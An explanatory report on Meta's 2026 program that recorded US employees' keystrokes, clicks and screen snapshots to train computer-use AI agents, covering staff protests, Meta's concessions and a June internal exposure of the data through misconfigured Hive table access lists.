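# The June 2026 leak of private staff chats from Meta's employee-monitoring program for AI training

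## What the program recorded and why Meta wanted it

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) in April 2026. The program recorded how US employees used their work computers so that Meta could train AI models to operate software. In June an employee filed a security incident report because everyone at the company could access data from the program, including private conversations. On June 22 Meta said it would pause the recording while it investigated. A spokesperson told Paul and Singh of Reuters, which had reviewed internal documents on the exposure, that Meta had no indication so far that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

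Nearly everything known about the program comes from internal documents that Reuters, Business Insider and WIRED saw, and from the short statements that Meta's spokespeople gave in reply.

### The April launch

Two internal memos set out the plan. On Monday, April 20, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that the company would collect more internal data. The next day an AI research scientist posted the details in a channel belonging to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit that builds the company's models. Reuters saw both memos, and Khaleej Times published its report as *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). The monitoring tool would run on work-related applications and websites on US-based employees' computers, capturing mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and taking occasional snapshots of the screen. The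 scientist wrote that employees could improve the models "simply by doing their daily work".

At the end of May, Paul and Sterling of Reuters reported that Meta had shared with staff a list of more than 200 "work-related" applications and websites. A Meta spokesperson, Dave Arnold, confirmed the approximate number. The list included Gmail, Google Chat, the code editor VSCode and Metamate, Meta's internal AI assistant, according to The News' *Zuckerberg leaked audio shows Meta used employees to train AI*. An engineer could therefore spend a whole working day writing code, answering email, chatting with colleagues and putting questions to the assistant, all in applications on the list.

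Reuters said the tool took "occasional" snapshots but did not specify how often. Employees who examined the log files in May reported that MCI also collected other kinds of data, but Meta disputed this.

### How a recording becomes training data

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. It receives a screenshot, outputs an action, receives a new screenshot showing the result, and repeats this until it judges the task complete. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a paper on one such system, lists every action the agent can take. It can press or hold a key, type text, move the cursor to a coordinate, click, drag and scroll. It also has a few control actions, such as waiting for the screen to update or asking the user for information.

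To choose well among these, the model behind the agent needs many examples of screens paired with the action a competent person took next. Many developers therefore start with behavioral cloning, training the model to imitate recorded demonstrations. They may then use reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error and receives a reward for success. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) justifies the second stage on the grounds that imitation works for short sequences, but on long tasks small errors compound and the model often fails to recover from them.

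Meta has not disclosed its own procedure. In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) noted that the company had not explained how it used the data or whether it had trained any model on it. The following description is therefore of the publicly known method, which Meta may have varied.

*OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a full method, published with its data and models. Its recording tool runs in the background on a person's own computer and captures screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, a machine-readable outline of the buttons and text on the screen. MCI collected similar mouse and keyboard signals but took snapshots of the screen instead of video.

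The raw record is too dense to train on, because a typical task can produce thousands of low-level events. Wang and colleagues first reduce cursor movements to the start and end points of clicks and drags, merge successive turns of the scroll wheel into one scroll, and combine consecutive key presses into a single string of text. Then they pair each remaining action with a picture of the screen just before it. For mouse clicks, they use a frame from before the cursor began to move, because a pointer already on the correct button would reveal the answer.

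What remains is a sequence of screen states *s* and actions *a*, under an instruction *I* that describes the goal. The model learns the probability

P(aᵢ | I, s₀, a₀, …, sᵢ),

which is how likely each possible action is at step *i*, given the goal, the earlier screens and actions, and the current screen. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the action the person really took becomes more probable.

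Take a dropdown menu, which was one of Meta's own examples. Suppose an employee is filing a bug report and wants to change its priority from Medium to High. She moves the cursor to the priority field, clicks, looks down the list that opens and clicks High. The recorder may log hundreds of cursor positions along the way, but after the reduction only two pairs are left:

| Screen before the action | Recorded action |
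| --- | --- |
| The form, with the priority field closed and reading "Medium" | Click at (640, 410) |
| The same form, with a list open under the field: Low, Medium, High | Click at (640, 482) |

The model can learn from the first pair that the options stay hidden until somebody opens the field, and from the second that it should click the line whose label matches the goal. It learns almost nothing from one example, since it could memorize the coordinates. Memorized coordinates are useless across thousands of forms whose menus differ in position and wording, so the model has to rely on what is on the screen. If a colleague reaches the same field with the Tab key and types H, the model can also learn a keyboard shortcut to the same result.

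Screen-action pairs are fairly weak training material on their own. When Wang and colleagues trained a model directly on about 27,000 recorded tasks, it succeeded on 4.4 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop work. Their results improved considerably after they had another AI model write out, for each step, what the screen showed, what had happened so far and why the next action made sense. With this added reasoning, more recordings and a lot of general training data, their largest model reached 45.0 percent on a corrected version of the benchmark. A company that wants to build agents from recordings of its staff will therefore probably have a model describe the screens in words, as well as matching them to clicks.

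### Why private chats end up in the data

The people who made the OpenCUA recordings demonstrated tasks in applications from a set list, signed consent forms, and could review and edit each demonstration before submitting it. Meta's tool ran while employees did their jobs, and Bosworth told them they could not opt out on a company laptop.

*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein et al., 2026) is a closer parallel to Meta's approach. The researchers recorded what people naturally did on their devices and labeled it afterwards, a method they call passive supervision. Their main dataset covers about 1,800 hours of phone use by 20 people over a month. Because the people recorded didn't state their goals, a vision-language model (one that takes in both images and text) describes each action from the screenshots.

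Shaikh and colleagues separately tested those descriptions with and without a log of clicks and keystrokes, using three ten-minute sessions of computer use. Two of the researchers compared descriptions from four versions of the pipeline with a correct account of the session. Descriptions made from selected screenshots alone won about 50 percent of their comparisons, and adding the input log raised that to about 86 percent. The researchers attributed the gain to short bursts of keyboard work, such as a single typed command, which are easy to miss in screenshots. That is a decent technical reason to record keystrokes as well as screens, though recording both also captures the most information.

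In a chat window, a colleague might write that he will miss Thursday's meeting because of a hospital appointment, and the employee might reply that she hopes it goes well. The screen before her action shows his whole message, and her action, once the key presses are merged into text, is her reply. This pair of screen and action has the same form as the dropdown pair, and the basic procedure does not distinguish between them. If another model then describes the screen in words, its description may mention the appointment again.

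A company can keep such material out by leaving mail and chat off the list of recorded applications, masking text before storing it, or filtering the data later. Meta did not leave mail and chat off the list. Paul and Sterling reported on a question-and-answer document in which Meta acknowledged to employees that MCI would capture the contents of emails and direct messages sent to US staff, including those from colleagues abroad.

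Arnold answered that the tool focused on how people interact with computers, not on the content of their screens. That purpose is plausible, since a model learning how to send a message doesn't need the details of the hospital appointment. But interaction and content are hard to separate in the data, because a click at (640, 482) can't be interpreted without the word "High" underneath it.

### Meta's case for recording its own staff

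Meta said it wanted the data to teach its models skills they lacked. In an internal announcement, reported by Business Insider and quoted by Business Standard, the company said its models did well at research and coding but "still lack some of the basic ways that humans use computers", such as dropdowns and keyboard shortcuts. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told Reuters that if the company was to build agents for everyday computer tasks, its models needed real examples of people moving the mouse, clicking buttons and working through menus.

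Such examples are scarce, because people publish plenty of text online but hardly anybody publishes a log of their clicks. *CUA-Suite* (2026) describes its expert video recordings of desktop work as the largest open collection of their kind, yet they total roughly 55 hours, about what seven people work at their desks in a day. Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, complained of the shortage in 2024, when he ran the data-labeling company Scale AI. "There's no pool of really valuable agent data that's just sitting around anywhere," he told an interviewer, in a remark that Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quoted at the time of the launch. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI in 2025.

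Other companies wanted similar material. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, mentions a January report that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from their previous jobs and telling them to remove confidential material first.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff that employees were a better source of this kind of data than contractors, who usually provide it. He was speaking at a company-wide meeting on April 30 (one account places it in May), and the media organization More Perfect Union obtained a recording. In *Meta Gives Workers Pause Button on Controversial Tracking Tool*, Turner quotes him as saying that AI models "learn from watching really smart people do things" and that the average intelligence of Meta's employees was significantly higher than that of the people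 one could hire through contractors. The News adds that he expected training on the real work of Meta's engineers to improve its models' coding faster than competitors could match. He also conceded that the company was telling employees less about the program than it normally would, and said that full detail was not strategically in their interest.

Zuckerberg's argument differs from the one in the launch memo. Showing a model how to use a dropdown menu doesn't take unusual intelligence. If the intelligence of the staff matters, the models are supposed to learn something more like judgment, such as which file to open, what to change in the code or how to answer a question. Most of that is found in the content of the work rather than in mouse movements. The stronger his argument is, the harder it is to accept that the content was incidental.

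The argument is hard to judge because the published excerpts include no test comparing employees with contractors. Wang and colleagues trained what was then the strongest open computer-use model with demonstrators hired through crowdsourcing platforms and annotation companies, so paid volunteers seem to be good enough, at least for basic skills.

In an interview filmed in late June, Bosworth said that variety mattered far more than a high volume of the same thing, according to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed 'where it wasn't supposed to go'*. The OpenCUA results loosely support this. Adding recordings made mostly on Windows and macOS to a set from Ubuntu, a version of Linux, raised a small model's score on OSWorld from 9.8 to 18.5 percent, even though the benchmark runs on Ubuntu. But the total number of recordings also grew, so the gain can't be credited to variety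 alone. Bosworth's point still counts against recording most of the US workforce all day, because thousands of engineers using the same few tools will produce many near-duplicates.

### Agents, layoffs and the promises made at launch

MCI was part of a larger plan. In his April memo, Bosworth described a company in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct them, review the results and help them improve. The agents were to detect where a person had felt the need to step in, so that they could do better the next time. Bosworth did not explain how Meta would train them, but Stone acknowledged that the MCI data would be among the inputs. A month before the memo, according to Khaleej Times, Meta had created an engineering team called Applied AI, whose agents were eventually to do most of the work of building, testing and shipping Meta's products.

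In the same week as the memos, Meta confirmed that it would lay off 10 percent of its workforce, about 8,000 people, and leave another 6,000 open positions unfilled. The layoffs were due to start on May 20. By then the recording had run for barely a month, so agents trained on it are very unlikely to have taken over those jobs. But Meta was collecting demonstrations of its employees' work while many of them waited to hear whether they would lose their jobs, and it had told them that it wanted agents to do most of that work in future.

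Meta and its executives gave several assurances about the data:

- Stone said that Meta would not use it for performance assessments, or for anything else besides training models. Zuckerberg repeated at the staff meeting that none of it was for "surveillance or performance tracking".
- Stone also said that safeguards were in place to protect "sensitive content". He did not say which types of data the tool would leave out.
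- Bosworth told employees that the project had completed a privacy review, Meta's internal check of how a project handles data. When one of them asked what kind of review, he answered: "the usual kind?"
- Bosworth promised that the data would be "tightly controlled", a phrase that Landymore (2026), in *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up*, set against the events of June.

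Zuckerberg went somewhat further at the meeting, saying that the collected content carried no identifying information, that no human reviewers were watching it, and that content was "stripped out as much as is possible". Yet he also described the program as a way to "feed a very large amount of content into the AI model". Both remarks can be true only if Meta removed some kinds of content and kept others, and he did not say which.

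According to screenshots that Platformer obtained, employees asked how Meta would avoid capturing their health or financial data, given that the tool could observe them in Gmail. Bosworth replied that Gmail was an approved context, and that people with concerns might do best not to check personal email on a work computer. That advice left part of the filtering to employees and did not protect the confidential messages they had to read and write for work. For those, they depended on safeguards that Stone had not described and on Bosworth's assurance that access would be tight, though he did not say who at Meta would be able to open the data.

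## What staff warned of before the leak, and what Meta changed

As soon as Meta's employees learned of the program, they began asking how the company would prevent misuse of the data. Over the next six weeks, some examined the tool's log files and others circulated a petition against it. Meta made some concessions on June 2, and the exposure became known later that month.

### The April questions

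The highest-rated reply to the announcement was "This makes me super uncomfortable. How do we opt out?", according to threads that Business Insider obtained and Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’* quoted. Bosworth answered that nobody could opt out on a company laptop, which drew crying, shocked and angry emoji. "Your callousness to the concerns of your own employees is concerning," another employee told him, according to Common Dreams (2026). Platformer pointed out that employees could technically avoid the tool by moving to Europe, where privacy law and worker protections kept Meta from installing it.

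Employees also asked about their own health and financial details, and how Meta would avoid capturing personal information about its users. For example, an engineer looking into a complaint about a hacked account may have the owner's name and phone number on her screen when the tool takes a snapshot. Bosworth's advice to keep personal email off the work computer did not protect the account owner's information.

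When employees asked what safeguards would prevent misuse, Bosworth replied that the project had completed a privacy review. This didn't fully answer the question, because a review can establish which protections a project should have but can't by itself keep anyone out of a database. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that he was more specific elsewhere, telling employees that Meta stored the program's data on the same systems as its other sensitive datasets, with the same protections and access limits. Relying on shared systems is reasonable, since they usually get more testing than a system built for one project. But an access control system only enforces the settings it is given, so if an engineer marks a table as open to all staff, any employee can open it.

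On Tuesday, April 21, Meta sent a follow-up memo acknowledging "a lot of concern". *Meta employees freak out at training their replacements* (Heath, 2026) reported that Meta assured staff in the memo that the tool would not read files or attachments, that Meta would mask screen content during training so the model could not memorize it, and that the raw data would be under "very tight access control".

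These assurances protected less than they might seem to. A tool that never opens a spreadsheet file can still take a snapshot of the spreadsheet while an employee has it on her screen. Language models sometimes memorize parts of their training data and reproduce them later, and masking during training addresses that problem. But as Heath describes it, Meta applied the masking when it trained a model, after the tool had already collected the screen content, so it would not have stopped a person with access to the raw data from reading it.

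### What employees found in the log files

By late May, one employee had analyzed MCI's log files, which record the program's own activity, in detail. She used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help. Meta had been pushing its staff to use such tools at work. She shared her findings in an internal post, and other employees replicated the analysis, Paul and Sterling reported on May 29.

According to the analysis, Meta had attached MCI to data security software that was already on the laptops. Companies use such software to notice when, say, somebody copies confidential code into a personal email, so it usually has deep access to what happens on a computer. The analysis found that this gave MCI four kinds of data that the April announcement had not mentioned:

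- changes that employees made to code
- the times at which their computers went to sleep and woke up
- the addresses of the web pages they visited
- whatever they copied and pasted through the clipboard

It also found that MCI then stored this material less securely, in unencrypted form.

The clipboard is probably the most sensitive item on the list. When an employee copies a password from a password manager into a login page, the page shows only dots and she types nothing, so a record of the clipboard would reveal the password, while a snapshot or keystroke log would not. Sleep and wake times are much less sensitive, but they roughly show working hours, and Meta had promised not to use the data to assess anyone's performance.

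The employee also wrote that so much data would be enough to build "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job", covering which dropdown to click but also what to select, where to paste a document and what to do next. That is closer to Zuckerberg's argument for recording Meta's own staff than to the basic computer skills the company cited at launch.

Two other employees told Reuters that her post later disappeared. Arnold, speaking for Meta, dismissed her findings as "fundamentally inaccurate". He would not discuss what she had claimed, or tell Reuters whether Meta had taken the post down. He also said that Meta had "carefully considered and mitigated potential privacy risks" in developing and deploying the tool.

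This denial is hard to assess because Arnold did not identify any errors. He may have meant that the tool did not record the clipboard, that Meta did encrypt the data, or only that Meta had no plan to model whole jobs. The replications support the analysis, since they make it unlikely that the findings came from one oddly configured laptop or a single mistake by Claude. They are weaker evidence if the people who repeated the analysis gave the same kind of files to the same AI model, which could have misread them in the same way each time. Employees had also complained that MCI used a lot of bandwidth, in some cases a whole month's home internet quota within days. That is consistent with a tool that collects a lot of data, but frequent screen snapshots could explain it without any clipboard data.

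The finding about storage is less certain than the list of data types. Log files can show fairly directly that a program records web addresses. If the employees were reading the files on their own laptops, that suggests those copies were unencrypted, but it would show little about the copies on Meta's servers, where the June exposure happened.

### The petition

The petition began circulating inside Meta around May 7. An engineer promoted it the following week in a post that nearly 20,000 coworkers saw, WIRED reported in mid-May. The engineer called the screen recording an invasion of privacy, but was more worried about a world in which people "are exploited for their training data".

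Employees also put up flyers in cafeterias and other shared areas of Meta's offices in California and New York. Two employees told WIRED that the company had taken some down, and that the ones on bathroom walls seemed to last longer. Meta declined to comment on the removals. Reuters' *Meta employees protest mouse tracking software amid growing unrest* (2026) noted that both the flyers and the petition cited the National Labor Relations Act, the US law that protects workers who organize over their working conditions. Some staff who were reluctant to sign the petition protested more quietly by putting off installing the software despite the reminders.

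*Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* opens by demanding that Meta not collect "computer-use" data from full-time staff, contingent workers or interns to train AI models. Most of the argument concerns consent, but the petitioners also warned about security. They wrote that, given how the tool works, it was "inevitable" that it would collect and store Social Security numbers, health information and other confidential material. Holding that material, they said, would create risks for Meta, "including the potential for breaches and unauthorized disclosure".

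They supported this with two earlier incidents at Meta. In 2024 the Irish data protection regulator fined the company €91 million for storing user passwords in plain text. In March 2026 an employee exposed sensitive user data to other employees by following mistaken instructions from an AI agent.

The petitioners also disputed that Meta had shown its safeguards to be adequate. Employees had asked which privacy reviews the project had gone through, including the "people data reviews" that Meta requires for processing employee data, but nobody had given them a completed review. This doesn't contradict Bosworth, who said that a review was complete but didn't say he would share it. The petitioners called the safeguards Meta had outlined vague. They also wrote that the company had let executives opt out, which they took to mean that its leaders had limited confidence in the protections. Meta may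 have had another reason, since executives handle merger plans and legal advice that a company might keep out of any dataset, however secure. But that reason would also apply to many of the lawyers and personnel staff who work under them.

The petitioners also cited California privacy law, which they said gave employees the right to know what data a company holds about them and to have it deleted or corrected. Meta had told staff in its question-and-answer document that it would "dissociate" the data from information identifying the employee, and therefore could not look up or delete any one person's records. Dissociation offers some protection because nobody could simply search for a colleague's records, but it doesn't remove names that appear in the chats themselves, such as when a manager addresses an employee by name.

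The organizers gave WIRED no signature count in mid-May. The total was above 1,000 by May 20, according to a New York Times figure cited by Common Dreams. Articles on the June 2 concessions, including The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked, for 30 minutes*, put it at more than 1,500. On June 22, WIRED wrote that more than 1,600 employees had signed during May. After Meta paused the program, the BBC's *Meta halts worker tracking for AI training due to privacy fears* gave a total of nearly 2,000. The 1,500 reported in early June and the 1,600 for May don't conflict because both are minimums.

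The nearly 2,000 signatories were about 2.5 percent of the 78,000 people Meta employed before the May layoffs. That share probably understates the opposition, because the copy of the petition lists signatories by name and job title, and many signed when the layoffs were still to come.

### The June concessions

Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in Meta Superintelligence Labs, announced the changes in a memo on June 2. Employees could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request an exemption from the program. The team had also reduced the tool's effect on battery life. To explain the changes, Kasriel wrote that Meta remained "confident in the privacy protections we put in place at launch", which had gone through "several layers of risk review", but had heard employees' concerns about personal data, battery life and control over the recording (Paul, 2026, *Exclusive-Meta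 scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*).

*Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* (Tolomia, 2026) lists three groups that could apply for an exemption: remote workers with limited bandwidth, people who regularly handle sensitive information, and people who can't easily keep a laptop on a charger. Only the second exemption concerns privacy. It is sensible, since recordings of a personnel specialist's screen are likely to contain far more confidential material than those of most engineers. But almost everyone at a large company sometimes gets a private message, and most employees would not have qualified for that reason.

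Meta gave those employees a pause button so they could "catch up on something personal", after which recording would resume automatically, according to heise's *After protests*. This works reasonably well for planned activities, such as booking a medical appointment, but not for an unexpected message, which the tool may capture before the employee can react. Even a conversation held entirely during a pause may remain visible in the chat window, where the next snapshot after recording resumes could capture it. The person at the other end had no pause button if she worked abroad, and her messages could also be captured if her colleague didn't think to pause.

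The pause and the exemptions also applied only to future recording. By June 2 the tool had been collecting data for about six weeks. An employee who obtained an exemption that day could stop adding to the dataset, but the data already recorded remained in it. Since the company had said it could not find or delete an individual's records, she probably had no way to have them removed.

In the memo, Meta also said it would summarize activity instead of recording the exact words employees typed, and would limit access to the raw data to a "handful" of engineers, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta scales back its employee tracking tool after staff backlash* (2026), which summarized a report by The Information. As described, summarizing was the most substantial concession. It also makes the data less useful for training, since a summary such as "replied to a colleague about a meeting" omits the text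 that a model would learn to produce.

How much the summarizing protected employees depends on where it happened. If it happened on the laptop, the exact words would never have reached Meta's servers, but if it happened on a server, the full text would have been there at least for a time. Meta's promise to restrict access to raw data implies that it still held some. WIRED reported that the tables exposed in June included "full prompts and transcriptions", though those may have been left over from before the change.

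The concessions did not satisfy the program's critics. The petitioners had asked Meta to stop collecting the data, and some employees kept demanding that after June 2. One told the BBC the 30-minute pause was "just an attempt at damage control". Another said that many technical staff were open to helping Meta improve its models, and that the anger came from the lack of consent. If so, Meta might have got much of its data by asking for volunteers, with fewer participants but much less opposition.

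### Which warnings fit the June failure

Bosworth attributed the June exposure to misconfigured access control lists, the settings that determine who may read data. He later said in an interview, covered in Business Insider's *Meta paused AI training on employee keystrokes*, that a Meta researcher had put the data somewhere "it wasn't supposed to go". In both accounts, the problem was that the wrong people inside Meta could read stored data.

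The log-file analysis did not predict the June leak. Encryption makes data unreadable without a key, which helps if a thief takes a laptop or copies a disk. But a database that encrypts its files will normally decrypt them for any user who has permission to query them. If everyone in the company has that permission, everyone can read the table whether or not it is encrypted, and the right permissions would keep ordinary staff out of even an unencrypted table. Encryption would have helped in June only if a few people had held the keys separately, which amounts to a second access control.

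The other part of the analysis is more relevant. If the tool also collected clipboard contents and web addresses, an access failure could expose more data, which would make the failure more serious but not more likely.

The petition came closer to anticipating the leak, since "unauthorized disclosure" fairly describes the risk of open permissions, but the phrase would fit almost any security failure. The petitioners' March example was more relevant because it also involved sensitive data becoming visible to Meta's own employees without an outside attacker. They were also right that the tool would collect confidential material, since the exposed tables contained private conversations.

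The petitioners were partly right about the privacy review. It had taken place, as Bosworth said in April, but he conceded in June that the program's implementation had fallen short of the review's standards. Showing employees the completed review, as they had asked, would probably not have prevented that, but checking the live permissions against it might have.

Of the staff's warnings, the April question about misuse was the closest to what happened, although the employees who asked it made no specific prediction. Meta answered with promises about access that it later failed to keep. Kasriel repeated the main promise on June 2, when he told staff that only a few engineers could see the raw data. Meta discovered the exposure on June 18, according to Kasriel in eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*.

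A former employee who had joined the earlier opposition called the lapse "a mess" and said workers had warned leadership about the risks to employee and customer data. Another employee, writing in an internal group, was "incensed" despite seeing no evidence of malicious access. Quartz (2026), quoting Business Insider, reported the employee's complaint that the data "wasn't locked down as originally promised".

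## How the collected data became open to all staff

Meta discovered the exposure on June 18, 2026, and its engineers applied a fix within four hours, but it failed. On June 22, an engineer filed a security notice about the data, and Meta said the same day that it would pause the recording.

### From Thursday to Monday

The Thursday part of this timeline comes from Stephane Kasriel, the vice president who had announced the June 2 concessions. Outlook Business describes a security patch that failed to lock down access to the data, while eWeek describes a first fix that stopped working, after which Meta had to restrict access further. Kasriel's reported remarks fit both accounts, so the patch may never have closed off all the data, or it may have done so and then failed. His remarks also do not include a time for the second repair. Some of the data therefore stayed open for more than four hours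 after Meta knew about the problem, and possibly until Monday.

Neither account gives a start date for the exposure. Meta announced the recording on April 21, so by that Thursday data from the program could have been open to all staff for about eight weeks, or only since that morning.

An engineer wrote in the Monday notice that anyone inside the company had been able to open databases full of MCI data. The engineer put the extent of the problem at "45,000 hive tables", WIRED reported. According to Quartz, the notice led to the pause.

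It isn't clear how the notice relates to the discovery four days earlier. Business Standard credits a Meta engineer with discovering the exposure but does not date the discovery. Perhaps the engineer found the problem on Thursday and wrote it up for a wider audience once its extent was known. Or somebody else found it on Thursday, and the engineer found tables still open on Monday, which would explain how Meta learned that its fix had failed. The second version fits Meta's behavior slightly better. The company did not move to stop recording until Monday, which makes more sense if managers believed until then that they had solved the problem. Friday was Juneteenth, a federal holiday, and a weekend followed, so fewer people than usual were probably at work to notice the exposure.

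### The SEV 2 grade

The engineer's notice was a SEV, Meta's internal incident report. Meta grades SEVs from 0 (most severe) to 5, and graded this one a 2.

On Meta's scale, lower numbers mean more serious incidents. Business Insider had to correct its article on this point. Only two grades are more serious than SEV 2, which SQ Magazine calls a high-priority alert. Without Meta's criteria for each grade, the number shows roughly how urgent the company thought the incident was on June 22, but not how many employees it affected or how much data was open.

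### What 45,000 Hive tables are

Apache Hive is software for storing and querying very large datasets. Engineers at Facebook, now Meta, originally built it. A Hive table resembles a spreadsheet, with named columns and any number of rows, except that the rows are stored in files spread over many machines. To read a table, an employee writes a short query in a language similar to SQL, the standard language for databases. The query might request every row from a particular day. Hive keeps a catalog of which files belong to which table, so the employee needs only the table's name and permission to read it.

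*Data engineering at Meta*, an overview of the company's internal tools, describes a data warehouse of millions of Hive tables that is too large to fit in one data center. The 45,000 tables were therefore at most a couple of percent of the warehouse, though that is still a lot for a two-month-old program.

The 45,000 figure is the number of tables, though it could be mistaken for a number of employees because a company of Meta's size could plausibly have that many. One table can hold rows about thousands of employees, and one employee's messages can appear in hundreds of tables. The figure also doesn't measure the volume of data, because a table may have a few rows or billions.

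If all of the tables came from the program, Meta created nearly 800 a day between the launch and June 18. People don't make tables that fast by hand, so automated jobs probably produced most of them. One possible source is model training. When Meta trains a model across many machines, it may use temporary tables to hold the data between steps, according to its engineering post about Policy Zones, a system for controlling how data moves (Meta, 2025). The engineer may also have counted every table in the area where the data ended up, including some unrelated to the program, but the engineer's description of databases full of MCI data is some evidence against this.

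### How an access control list works

The access control list (ACL) for a payroll table might allow the payroll team to read it and one program to add rows. When somebody queries the table, a permission service blocks the query unless that person, or a group they belong to, is on the list.

Nobody could maintain millions of such lists name by name. In a post on access to its data warehouse, Meta (2025) explains that it arranges tables in a hierarchy, like nested folders, under the teams responsible for them. It also grants access through roles based on business needs, so an employee can take on the role that fits her current task. An employee who needs a restricted table has to request permission from the team that owns it, but some tables are unrestricted.

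This is reasonable for a company whose engineers work with data all day, since they would get little done if they had to request access to every table. But it makes "open to all staff" a normal setting. The software handles a table of private conversations with that setting the same way it handles a table of server temperatures, and an employee who opens the conversations has not bypassed any access controls.

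### Bosworth's account of the cause

Bosworth blamed misconfigured ACLs, WIRED reported, and conceded that the implementation had fallen short of the privacy review's standards.

In an interview covered by The Next Web, Bosworth told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, that the data was "quite secure" and that very few employees had access to it. He said the researcher who misplaced it had been "working downstream with that data", which had been transformed by the time it ended up in the wrong place inside Meta. He also said there had been no breach, meaning nobody had got in from outside, and that Meta did not suspect foul play. None of the published accounts mentions an outside attacker. According to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, the internal documents that Reuters reviewed also described the data as having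 inadvertently become accessible to all staff.

Bosworth's two explanations, that the permission lists were misconfigured and that the data was in the wrong place, could describe the same mistake. Downstream researchers process one system's output and store the result, often in new tables, each with its own permissions. If those permissions admitted everyone, both explanations would be correct.

On this reading, the access list for the original recordings may have been correct. Kasriel's June 2 promise to limit the raw data to a few engineers may have remained literally true while processed versions of the same recordings were open to the whole company. Those versions evidently still contained sensitive material, since the exposed tables included private conversations.

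Bosworth gave this account early, in a late June interview, when he said Meta was "locking the whole thing down" until it could establish what had happened. The company declined to add anything when the interview came out. Bosworth had also promised employees in April that the data would be tightly controlled, so an account that blamed one researcher's slip suited him better than one that blamed missing safeguards. Still, his account is plausible and unflattering to Meta.

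People often save files in the wrong place, and a company with tens of thousands of employees has to expect it. The researcher's mistake explains how the data ended up in the wrong location, but not why Meta's systems allowed a copy of restricted data to be less restricted than the original. Bosworth's remark about the implementation comes closer to explaining that, though he did not say which standard Meta had missed.

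### An illustration of how a fix can fail

The following example is fictional, including the names of the tables. It shows how a quick and sensible repair can leave data open.

Suppose the original recordings are in a table called recordings_raw, which only six engineers can read. One of them wants to turn the recordings into training data, so she sets up a nightly job that reads the day's recordings and writes three new tables. The first contains sentences assembled from the key presses, the second contains an AI model's descriptions of the screens, and the third pairs each screen with the action that followed.

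She has the job write to a research area where new tables are open to all employees by default. That suits most of what her team keeps there, such as benchmark scores. But new tables get their permissions from the area where she creates them, not from recordings_raw, so by the next morning everyone at the company can read all three.

A colleague looking for something else opens one of them and finds a private message about a hospital appointment. He reports that he can read recordings from the program. The engineer on call goes to the table she knows about, recordings_raw, and cuts its access list from six people to two. She checks that an ordinary account can't open the table and, less than an hour after starting, reports the problem as fixed.

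| Table | Contents | Readers before the repair | Readers after the repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| recordings_raw | Clicks, key presses and snapshots | Six engineers | Two engineers |
| typed_text | Key presses joined into sentences | All employees | All employees |
| screen_descriptions | An AI model's account of each screen | All employees | All employees |
| training_examples | Screens paired with actions | All employees | All employees |

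The repair does not affect the copies because a derived table holds its own rows. When somebody queries typed_text, the system reads that table's files without going back to the source. Even deleting recordings_raw would leave the message about the hospital appointment readable in the other tables.

The engineer might learn of all three copies and close them on Thursday afternoon, while the default for the research area stays unchanged. If the nightly job creates new tables with the date in their names, it would then write another open set that evening, and the data would be partly open again by Friday morning.

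Meta has not published why its first fix failed. Engineers may have repaired only the source, which would match Outlook Business's description of a patch that failed to lock down access. Or the next night's job may have undone the repair, which would match eWeek's description of a fix that did not hold. The reason may also have been something else. But an incomplete repair is plausible given the scale of the problem. Closing 45,000 tables in four hours would mean changing about three every second, so engineers must either have changed the settings in bulk or not yet have known about all of the tables on Thursday.

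### The controls Meta says it has

Meta's engineering blog describes several controls meant to prevent this kind of failure or help clean up after it. The posts mostly concern data about users of Meta's apps. Bosworth told employees in April that the program's data had the same protections as Meta's other sensitive datasets, but Meta has not said publicly whether those protections included these controls.

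One of them traces where data has gone, which engineers call data lineage. A post by Meta (2025) explains how the company maps its data flows. The programs that run queries in the warehouse log them, and an analyzer works out which table each query read and which it wrote. In the fictional example, a query that read recordings_raw and wrote typed_text would add an arrow between those two tables. But if a script reads a table, passes the text through an AI model and saves the result, the reading and the writing may appear in the log as unrelated events, so Meta uses other information, such as the job's identifier, to connect them.

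With such a map, engineers can start from a source and find its copies. They follow the arrows to the next tables, discard those that don't contain the sensitive data, and repeat from the remaining ones until they find no more. The engineer in the example needed to do this. It could also have helped Meta on June 18 if the map covered the program's tables. However, developers have to make some of the decisions about which tables to keep, and with tens of thousands of candidates, that could easily take more than four hours.

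Policy Zones is intended to stop the bad copy from appearing. Meta writes that it used to rely on conventional controls such as access control lists (ACLs), but that for a large privacy control these required "frequent and exhaustive audits of many individual assets". Policy Zones uses labels on the data, and its main rule is that data derived from a source must be at least as restricted as the source.

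In the example, an engineer would first put a label on recordings_raw. When the researcher's job tried to write typed_text, Policy Zones would identify the query's source and destination and check whether the destination had the same label. If it didn't, the system would either add the label or show her an error telling her to fix the job. Once the job passed, Policy Zones would issue a signed token, which the permission service would use in its own final check before letting the job access the data. The label limits only what the data may be used for, so Meta still needs the ACL to limit who may read it.

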